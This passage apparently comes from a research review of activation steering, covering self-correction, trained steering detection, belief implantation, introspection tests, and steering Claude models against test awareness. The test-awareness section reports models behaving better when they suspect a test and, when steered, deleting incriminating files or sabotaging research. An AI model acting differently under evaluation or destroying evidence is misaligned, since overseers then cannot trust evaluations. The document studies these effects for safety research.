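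McKenzie and colleagues tested this with a prefill, which is text that someone else inserts into the model's reply as if the model had written it. They cut the first 500 to 2,000 characters from steered, off-topic replies, pasted them into fresh replies by Llama-3.3-70B with the steering off, and let the model continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the pasted text, compared with 2% to 3% on the same prompts with steering on. The steered rate is lower than the 7.4% above because the test used only prompts on which the model had stayed off topic for a while, which excludes those where it corrected itself early. About 95% of the unsteered model's second attempts were better than the first, compared with about half of the steered model's.

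The sceptic is therefore largely right about the moment of restart. Off-topic text is enough to trigger it, and steering makes it rarer. The 7,892 unsteered replies contained no restarts, which also fits this explanation, since a model that stays on the subject produces no off-topic text to trigger one.

The text after the restart is harder to explain, because the reply often stays on the subject even though the vector is still applied at every token. A few sensible sentences might be enough to keep it there. To test this, the researchers took 447 recoveries and gave the steered model an opening of the same length that an unsteered model had written on the right topic. Its continuations averaged 30.4 points, compared with 8.7 for steered replies without such an opening and 54.5 for the text that had actually followed the restarts. Sensible context thus accounts for about half of the improvement,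 and McKenzie and colleagues consider the other half the real puzzle.

But the comparison may make the model look better than it is. They define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. If all 447 cases met that definition, the 54.5 comes only from replies selected because they improved, while the continuations of the borrowed openings include both good and bad ones. This selection would produce some gap even if context alone explained the recoveries. A cleaner test would paste the model's own restart and first corrected sentences into new steered runs and score the continuations.

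There is some evidence that processes inside the model contribute to these recoveries. The researchers found 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B whose activity differs between answers that match their question and answers that don't. When they held these features at zero, recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to 26 random features of similar activity had no such effect. But about half of the original 26 were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so the set doesn't simply detect off-topic answers. The features may also be responding to the words the vector produced rather than to the vector itself.

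Even if the sceptic is entirely right, the restart would still be the model's own in the functional sense, because the same network does it more often when nobody is steering. People also catch many of their mistakes by rereading what they have written. The sceptic's account does rule out the stronger claim that the model perceives the interference itself. Llama-3.3-70B corrects a bad paragraph, possibly without any information about why it was bad.

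### Asking and training for more corrections

An instruction can make restarts far more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of replies and recovered in 14.8%. One of five other wordings they tried told the model that an autoencoder feature was steering it and gave the feature's label. Across the five models, advice to watch for going off topic improved scores more than naming the cause did. One would expect this if the model works from the text, because it can check a paragraph for relevance but may have no way to use the information that a vector is present.

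The figures separate into how often the model restarts and how often a restart helps:

| Llama-3.3-70B | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer | Recoveries among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | about 51% | 3.8% |
| Steered, told to watch for going off topic | 31.7% | about 47% | 14.8% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters of off-topic text pasted in | 13.5% | about 95% | about 13% |

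The instruction quadruples the restarts and leaves their success rate where it was. Removing the vector nearly doubles the success rate.

Fine-tuning had a similarly one-sided effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that go off topic, admit it and start again, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the corrected parts, mixed in varying proportions with ordinary answers. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model may have learned to announce a restart without gaining the ability to improve its answer, or the steering may limit how good a second attempt can be. The experiment, which used one small model and never steered it during training, cannot distinguish these explanations.

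### Models trained to detect the vector

A model might do better if it could recognise the vector itself. Models seldom can without training for it, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, showed that they can learn to. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether a concept had been injected, and which one. To make a vector for each of 500 concepts, they took the activations for the prompt "Tell me about" plus the concept and subtracted the average for 152 neutral words. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the network. Some training examples had no injection, some had random noise, and some had a prompt that hinted at the wrong concept.

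On 121 new concepts, the best of the seven models, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. In the main test, none of the seven reported an injection when there was none. The signal reaches the model's report through its activations and not through odd text in the reply, because the injection happens before the reply begins.

However, the detector works reliably only on some steering vectors. In the Gemma model that the researchers studied most closely, the detection rate was close to zero at weak strengths and above 90% at four times the weakest strength used in training. The model detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in training, but almost never detected equally large ones built with other methods, such as principal component analysis. It had learned to recognise a family of directions, so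 an operator who built vectors differently could avoid detection.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then checked whether the trained models could resist. They asked 150 factual questions and steered each model towards a particular wrong answer. The last two columns show how often it gave that answer, averaged over six strengths:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Concepts named | Steered wrong answers before training | Steered wrong answers after training |
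|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five became easier to steer. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, against 1% before training, and steering with a compliance vector widened the gap further.

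Damage from the fine-tuning seems a likelier cause of the rise in wrong answers than detecting the vector. The rise doesn't follow the detection rate, since Qwen 2.5 7B detected most injections and changed least. Gemma, which changed most, also lost the most general ability, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The measure also adds to the rise, because strong steering often made the untrained models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer.

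The results support only the weaker conclusion that learning to detect steering did not protect models from it. But in the detection trials, researchers injected concepts and asked about injections, while in the resistance trials they injected wrong answers and asked about facts. Nobody established that a model had detected a particular vector and then been steered by it anyway.

### Noticing and undoing

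Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest a mechanical reason for the gap. In the trained Gemma model, the layers above the injection gradually turn the different concept vectors towards one shared direction, and the model's report that it detects something depends on that direction. But nothing subtracts the injected vector, so it continues to affect what the model writes about everything else. To cancel it, the network would need a further computation that feeds the detected signal back with the opposite sign, and the training never rewarded one.

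For this reason, the fourth of the five questions, whether the model can notice the effect and correct it, needs separate answers for noticing and correcting. A model that reports an injected wrong answer and then gives it anyway has departed from its baseline just as far as one that gives it silently, although the report gives the reader a reason to distrust the answer. Conversely, a low rate of reported steering doesn't show that steering worked, since a model might drift back to the subject without comment.

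One experiment comes close to that opposite case. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered the open model OLMo-2-32B toward positive or negative valence (how good or bad something is for the one who undergoes it) and gave it a tool that removed the steering. At the strongest negative setting, the model used the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4% to 5% for positive ones. On one turn when it used the tool, it also wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and so couldn't say how things were going for it.

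The comparison with random vectors rules out a general habit of resetting whenever something is unusual, but it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the steering or the steering directly produced the resets. In ordinary text, people who are having a bad time often ask to stop or start over, so a negative vector might make a call to a reset tool more likely, just as the bridge feature made talk of fog more likely.

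## Does steering change the model's judgement or only its answer?

The doubt about the reset tool applies to steering in general. If a vector turns a model's "no" into a "yes", the model may now judge the matter differently, or its judgement may be the same and only the word "yes" more likely. A single reply looks the same either way, so the evidence has to come from other things that depend on the judgement, as in the colour example.

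### A changed value and the next step

Suppose somebody adding up a bill had written down 12, but the total in their head changed to 15. Adding an item that cost 4 would give them 19, and adding one that cost 10 would give them 25. Somebody merely compelled to say "19" would say it whatever the next item cost.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set up a version of this for language models. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the current state after each move. Each state consists of a tally, which doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and a single bit, P or R, which does. The model therefore has to track the bit step by step.

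The researchers gave the model a correct record up to some point, then changed its activations at the latest P or R without changing the letter in the text. They had computed the average activations for states that differ only in this bit, and they added the difference between these averages, restricted to 16 of the 3,584 dimensions.

Depending on the tally, a move either keeps the bit or flips it. Suppose the text shows R and the edit changes the internal value to P. The next letter should then be:

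| Next move | No edit | Model reasons from P | Edit only pushes the letter P |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the bit | R | P | P |
| flips the bit | P | R | P |

The second row distinguishes the two explanations, because a model that reasons from the edited value writes R there, whereas a push towards P would produce P.

The model's next letter fitted the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. When the same kind of edit was made in random dimensions, the letter fitted in about 2% of cases. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited value and swapped the next move, the next letter usually changed to match. They also copied in activations from another run in which a different letter came next. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. A second model, Mistral-7B, scored 93% and 94%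 on the main test.

The design has a weakness because the bit has only two values, so flipping it now also flips it after the next move, whatever the move is. A model that follows the edited value therefore always writes the opposite of its original answer, and an edit that somehow only reversed the next letter would score just as well. But to reverse that letter, the network would still have to combine the move with the old bit, which is most of what reasoning from a state involves. A task with three or more hidden values would be a cleaner test.

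This is the best evidence so far that a model can reason from a change nobody told it about. The edit alters a small part of the model's intermediate results, and the model then computes from the altered version as usual.

### Function vectors

Steering vectors are rarely built with such care. A function vector, a common kind, makes a model perform a task such as translation without being told to. To build one, researchers show the model ten example pairs (dog → perro, cat → gato) and find the parts of the attention mechanism whose outputs best restore the task when the pairs are scrambled. They average those outputs over many correctly paired prompts and add the result to the model's activations.

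On the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, compared with 80% for the targeted edit. But only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the targeted edit used, so the similar success rates don't show that both methods changed the same internal value.

Translation has no running state with a known rule, so Shih and colleagues could not repeat the full test there. They tested a weaker prediction. If a function vector puts the model into the state it would normally be in when doing the task, then copying the real activations from a correct prompt into the same place should also work. So should the vector at the size of the natural difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt. They tried converting verbs from present to past in Qwen and translating English to Spanish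 in Llama, with 64 new prompts each. A score of 1 means that the intervention helped the right answer as much as copying the correct activations at every remaining layer:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Working strength relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

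The vectors therefore worked without recreating the model's normal state at that layer. This fits a separate mathematical proof that steering generally produces activations that no prompt produces.

The vectors may still have done more than push an answer, because the real activations also failed at that layer, perhaps because later layers went on reading the shuffled examples at earlier positions. A task state could be spread over many tokens and layers, and a large vector might produce it in an unusual way. A further test gives more direct evidence against a changed judgement. When the researchers kept the task but swapped the answer labels, the unsteered models used the new labels correctly, but the effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed with the old word.

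### Following the letter instead of the meaning

This mistake is easy to make with multiple-choice questions. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), researchers usually build the steering vector from activations at the answer letter, "(A)" or "(B)". The vector may then encode the letter as well as the trait.

An invented case shows the danger. A model has to say whether it is acceptable to read a colleague's diary, and without steering it answers "yes" 20% of the time. A vector that is supposed to make it more permissive in fact only adds 2 to the logit for the letter B:

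| Options | "Yes" without steering | "Yes" after a push towards B | "Yes" if the judgement had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = no, B = yes | 20% | 65% | 65% |
| A = yes, B = no | 20% | 3% | 65% |

A researcher who tests only the first layout sees "yes" rise from 20% to 65% and reports that the model has become more permissive. In the second layout, the same vector makes the model look stricter.

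Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran this check on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2. They mainly used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on a detail. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They built vectors from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected, using up to 2,048 pairs of situations for each. In these pairs, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then fixed the vector, its layer and its strength, and changed only what the letters stood for in up to 512 new pairs per vector.

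The figures below are changes in log-odds, averaged over the models and vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A figure of 3 means that steering multiplied the odds of one letter over another by about 20.

| A / B / C in the test | Push towards the old letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
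| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Steering kept pushing the model towards the old letter under every relabelling, but the push towards the intended meaning mostly disappeared and twice changed sign. Even the value of 2.18 is weak evidence of a changed judgement, because with A for taboo and B for expected, a vector that only lowers A and raises C still raises "expected" relative to "taboo".

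In further tests, the vector still had some effect when the options were labelled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, with Z and 3 taking the place of C. The effect depended much less on the order in which the options appeared. A component with 15% of the vector's squared length carried 96% of the push towards the old letter, and removing it did not reveal a stronger effect on meaning. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations at the end of the situation, before the model had seen any options, the letter effect fell by 98%.

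Steering doesn't always follow the letter. When Gao and colleagues averaged over all combinations of meaning, label and display order, steering followed the meaning more than the letter in Qwen (2.2 against 1.5) and the letter more in the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning under all five relabellings. Depth may explain some of that result, because they steered three of the four models at earlier layers there. On NormBank, too, steering halfway up the network followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, while steering nearer the output followed the letter more.

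Steering can affect free text differently from multiple-choice answers. Two Llama-2 models steered with a published vector for refusal became much more likely to pick the refusing option in a multiple-choice test, but did not refuse more often in free text. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) somewhat lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score but made free-text answers more sycophantic.

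A vector can also strengthen whichever answer the model already favours. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports this effect in a small Gemma model, using a vector built to favour correct answers. When the wrong answer was already likelier, the vector favoured the wrong answer. On a test where the model already favours the correct answer on most questions, this effect would look just like better judgement.

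Some evidence on the other side comes from varying when steering is applied. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model towards acting independently instead of asking the user for help. Applying the vector throughout cut the model's requests for help from one per task to about 0.1. Much of this effect remained when the vector was on only while the model read the task, but there was no detectable effect when it was on only while the model wrote. A vector that only favoured certain output words should have worked during writing, so this one seems to have changed how the model processed the task. The result may not generalise, because most layers of this model carry information forward differently from standard ones.

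### Using a claim and believing it

A model may reason from a changed value without holding on to it. People do the same when they accept a premise for the sake of argument, then return to their own view when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B held on to false claims it had been given or only reasoned from them. One such claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F).

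The researchers used three methods to implant a claim in the model. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model completes a one-sentence fact differently. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

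The researchers tested whether a model used a false claim by asking for things that depend on it indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents applied the false claims, while edited models mostly failed to. The researchers then tested whether a model kept the claim when told to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model. The document-trained models held to a claim less firmly when it contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

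Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. For most claims, these classifiers labelled the prompted falsehood true and the real fact false, even though the same models abandoned the falsehood in an argument. A stricter classifier could still pick out most of the implanted claims. A model can therefore abandon a claim even when its activations suggest that it treats the claim as true.

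The poor result for internal editing doesn't carry over directly to steering, which doesn't change the weights. Training can also change the result for prompts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each of which began with its fact in a special tag. They then prompted the model with new facts in the same tag. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

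Despite the 9% figure, the original model did respond to the tag. When it went along with a fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, as Grok did when it disclosed its instruction about South Africa. After training, the model mostly stopped attributing facts this way, but when challenged it still abandoned them more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. So how deeply a model believes a claim depends on how it was trained to treat that kind of input, and not only on where the claim enters.

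### Steering against test awareness

Developers now use steering to find out how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. A model that suspects one may behave better than it does in ordinary use, which is the behaviour developers want to measure. Steering against the suspicion is meant to restore that behaviour.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by destroying evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Anthropic chose 14 vectors related to this suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences in activations between two prompts, one calling the scenario fictional and the other calling it real. Anthropic steered away from each vector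 at every token.

All 14 made the remarks less frequent. Some also produced misbehaviour, usually in 5% of situations or fewer and at most in 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering. On 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent. On a set about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

Later cards report similar results. For Claude Opus 4.6, steering modestly increased misuse and compliance with harmful system prompts, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that steering made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. It adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In the June 2026 card for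 Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested far more often than earlier models did, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

There is a decent case that the misbehaviour is Sonnet 4.5's own disposition, which suspicion normally holds back. The prompt pairs mention fiction and testing, not right and wrong. Steering away from ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour. Such features are a better control than random noise because a model may respond to a meaningful direction even if it is the wrong one. When Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model, a function vector for a different task scored above 0.6, compared with 0.54 for the vector for the correct task and 0.18 for a random direction of the same size.

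Anthropic also sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 without steering it. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of four suspicion features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model misbehaved. A steering vector can't have created this weak link.

One reason to think steering created the behaviour is that Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the text. In one example, steering made the model delete incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic calls unusual for unsteered misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have put the model into a mode where it takes whatever actions are available, or may have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic also matched the size of the random controls only to the autoencoder features, not to this vector, which came from a prompt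 pair.

A vector may also represent more than its label suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors could combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, though it thinks this is unlikely. But in earlier experiments, Yap built separate vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, and all five mainly changed how readily the model acted without asking.

The Opus 4.6 card also raises the possibility that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, including with real users. If so, steering removes an ability the model would have in ordinary use, and the steered runs make the model look worse than it is.

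Steering may have changed the model's judgement that it was in a test, or it may only have stopped the model from saying so. The model would mention tests less often in either case. If its judgement had changed, it should also treat the scenario as real in other ways, for instance by handling money in it more carefully or showing surprise at a new clue that the company doesn't exist. In the Opus 4.6 case, thezvi reports that steering reduced the awareness the model voiced but had little effect on awareness it didn't voice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to write a marker when it recognises a test. A line in the system prompt shifted the marker more than steering vectors did.

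For these reasons, 8–9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if such situations were real. The true rate could be higher if the model still recognised the tests, or lower if the vectors impaired it. The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in these tests depends partly on internal features connected with suspicion.

One alternative is to leave the model unsteered and look at the runs in which it shows no sign of suspecting a test. The summary of the Mythos Preview results reports that internal measures detected awareness of testing in about 29% of audit scenarios, and treats behaviour in the rest as more reliable evidence. Those scenarios may differ in other ways, though, since something about them made the model less suspicious. Another alternative is to validate the steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests is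 already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. With such a model, researchers can check whether steering produces the behaviour the model was trained to show in ordinary use or behaviour it shows in neither setting.

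## Self-attribution: the injected word "bread"

In the experiments on judgement, researchers checked whether steered models' other answers fitted the change. Another approach is to ask a model whether it meant what it wrote, and see whether its answer changes when they alter its activations but keep the text the same.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine of Anthropic's Claude models.

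### A word the model didn't choose

The model reads a sentence and has to say at once which word it thinks of. In one trial, the sentence is about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Before the model can respond, the experimenter fills in its answer with the word "bread". This is a prefill, like the off-topic paragraphs that McKenzie and colleagues pasted into Llama's replies. The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 typically apologises and says it was an accident.

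The model could reach this correct answer in two ways. It could reread the conversation and find that "bread" doesn't go with a crooked painting, which anyone with the transcript could do. Or it could draw on what it had been about to say. The activations at the sentence contain information about the likely reply, and later layers can access them through attention. Lindsey calls this stored prediction the model's intention.

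To tell the two apart, Lindsey created the prediction artificially by adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence about the painting. Lindsey computed the vector from the prompt "Tell me about bread", much as Fonseca Rivera and Africa did for their concepts. This method, which Lindsey calls concept injection, is ordinary activation steering used to test what a model reports about itself. The sentence, the word "bread" and the question stay the same.

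With the vector in place, Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its intended word. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that the model said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. The word actually came from the experimenter, and Anthropic treats the model's account as confabulation, meaning an invented explanation offered as a real one. Later in this trial, the model backed away from its explanation.

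Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when the matching concept was injected, but only if the injection was in a certain range of layers. The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. It was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

Two controls show that the drop depends on which concept is injected and when. In the first, Lindsey injected the concept of a different, random word to test whether any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect. The drop was larger for the matching word. In the second, Lindsey injected the matching concept only after the word, when the model was asked whether it had meant the word, and found no similar drop.

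The scoring somewhat favored finding the effect. Lindsey cut each reply off after 20 tokens and didn't count it as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then backed away from the claim, as it did with "bread". The results therefore describe the model's first reaction, which it might have revised in a longer answer.

A more serious worry is that the vector may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the sentence now seemed related to bread, "bread" would look like a sensible answer, and the model could accept the word as its own without using any record of its plans. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten the text. But a model could copy every word and still associate the sentence with bread. The experiment shows that whether the model accepts the word as its own depends on its earlier activations,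 though it is less clear that those activations amount to a plan to say something.

### Swapping the stored plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) forged the record more thoroughly, using the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, in which one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The model had to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

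While a model runs, the software saves the numbers that attention reads from each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. G. and Lindsey replaced the saved numbers for the user's message with those from the other prompt in the pair, without changing the visible conversation.

| Beginning of the answer | Saved numbers for the user's message | The model's report |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own choice of food | original | not prefilled |
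| the model's own choice of food | from "Describe haggis" | prefilled |
| "Haggis is", inserted | original | prefilled |
| "Haggis is", inserted | from "Describe haggis" | not prefilled |

The swap made the model disown its own answers in all eight domains, at least when the researchers timed it right. They also tested whether the swap could make the model accept inserted text as its own, using the five domains where it reliably detected short insertions. Without the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The swap lowered this to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

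This method avoids a weakness of steering vectors, which often push activations much further than any real prompt would. The substituted activations came from a prompt that somebody could have sent. However, the swap makes it even harder to tell whether the model is recalling a plan or reading the prompt. If the model now reads the user's message as "Describe haggis", an answer about haggis fits the request, and the model can approve it without remembering its intentions.

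Most surprisingly, the swap still worked when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was finished, just before the model assessed it. The model apparently determines who wrote a word only when somebody asks, making the comparison from whatever the saved numbers contain at that point. An operator could therefore forge the evidence after the text is complete.

Models also react to text they didn't write in ways they don't report. G. and Lindsey found that models trained as assistants are much more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than someone else's, partly because of an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was. To test whether the reports about prefills used the same measure, they applied only the part of the swap that lay in the directions for surprise and uncertainty, and the verdict didn't change. When they applied only the rest, the verdict changed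 completely. A model can therefore detect that a text is unlike its own through one signal and base its answer about authorship on something else.

### Noticing the injection itself

Besides the "bread" trials, in which the vector misled the model about a word, Lindsey tested whether a model could notice an injected vector. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output, for example after noticing that it is writing about oceans. According to Anthropic, Golden Gate Claude seemed unaware of its obsession until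 it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released models claimed there was one. Unlike the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to detect steering, these models had no training for the task.

With weak vectors, the model usually failed to detect the injection. With strong ones, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "dust" reported a tiny speck, as if it could see it. Sometimes the model denied the injection but showed its effect in the next sentence, as when it wrote that it detected nothing and then that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

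Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that the experiments used only one or a few prompts each, and that training never includes such injections. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only the detection and the name of the concept against what they did. When the model adds that the thought feels intrusive or artificial, it may be making that up, perhaps because the prompt suggested it. Lindsey does not claim that the models have human-like self-awareness.

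### Shiller's objection

In a comment on Morris and Plunkett's (2025) post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, the philosopher Derek Shiller doubts that the "yes" in these trials has to come from noticing anything. In his analogy, someone bets a playwright $1,000 that the word "aardvark" can't be worked naturally into a play about Wilder Penfield, who stimulated patients' brains and asked what they felt. The playwright has a patient answer "yes" and describe an aardvark. The patient says "yes" because the line about the aardvark needs an introduction, not because the playwright sees an aardvark or has noticed anything unusual.

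A steering vector might act like the bet. Mild steering towards "ocean" makes a model write sentences that lead up to the word, for instance about liking to walk on the beach, rather than repeat it. "Yes, I detect an injected thought" would lead up to the word just as well. Morris and Plunkett call the general problem causal bypassing, meaning that an intervention produces an accurate report about an internal state by a route that doesn't depend on the state. They originally wrote that Lindsey's detection test was the only experiment that effectively ruled this out, but after Shiller's comment they added a note that it might not.

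If Shiller is right, the model should say "yes" less often when it has another way to bring up the concept. Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to the prompt to talk about a concept of the model's choice if it detected nothing. If the injection only made the model more likely to mention the ocean, it could now say "no" and choose the ocean. The model detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, about the same as before. Shiller called this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, though he still thinks something subtler could be going on.

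In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the incentive entirely with one prompt that promised a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. The two open models they tested, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

The wrong answers may be even harder for Shiller to explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test in large open models and found that the models can detect that something is off even when they can't reliably say what. The models then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If a model said "yes" to introduce the injected concept, it should name that concept next. Lindsey had seen something similar with random vectors, which stand for no known concept. At a high strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials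 and named words with no discernible pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

In a test described in a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, the researcher injects a concept into one of five sentences and the model has to say which one, so the result doesn't depend on the model answering "yes". If the concept is the ocean, being more likely to talk about the ocean would not help the model choose between the third sentence and the fourth. The commenter reports that accuracy grows with model size.

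The objection has less force against the "bread" result. The model might claim the word only because the injection gives it a tendency to talk about bread, and the invented short story would fit that explanation. But the late injection should have created the same tendency, since it put the concept right where the model was about to answer, and it didn't make the model claim the word. A tendency to talk about bread is therefore not enough, and the vector has to be in the place where a plan to say "bread" would have been.

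### Why models usually say no

A rate of 20% could mean that models seldom register an injection, or that they register it more often than they report it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model towards one of nine concepts while it processed a prewritten opening exchange. They then removed the steering vector, asked the model whether a concept had been injected, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. Because the text was the same with or without steering and the vector was no longer active, the model could detect the injection only through the numbers saved from the opening exchange.

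When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Inside the network, the signal for "yes" built up in the later layers and then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Some information about the injected concept also survived. When the model had to pick the concept from a numbered list, these later layers favoured "programming" almost every time under the best prompt, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

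The model did not have to be persuaded that introspection is possible. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it did well without the document, and best with meaningless filler text of the same length. The document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

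Among the control questions, injection barely changed answers to easy factual ones, but on those that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Part of the shift on the injection question may therefore come from injection lowering the model's confidence in a "no" that was already uncertain.

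Macar and colleagues traced the default "no" in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. Features in the first group, soon after the injected layer, respond to unusual activity in many directions. They turn down the second group, in later layers, which otherwise pushes the model to deny that anything has happened. Naming the concept depends on largely different layers, which would explain why a model can detect an injection and still guess "apple".

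This mechanism comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training on good answers alone did not produce the ability to tell the difference. That ability first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

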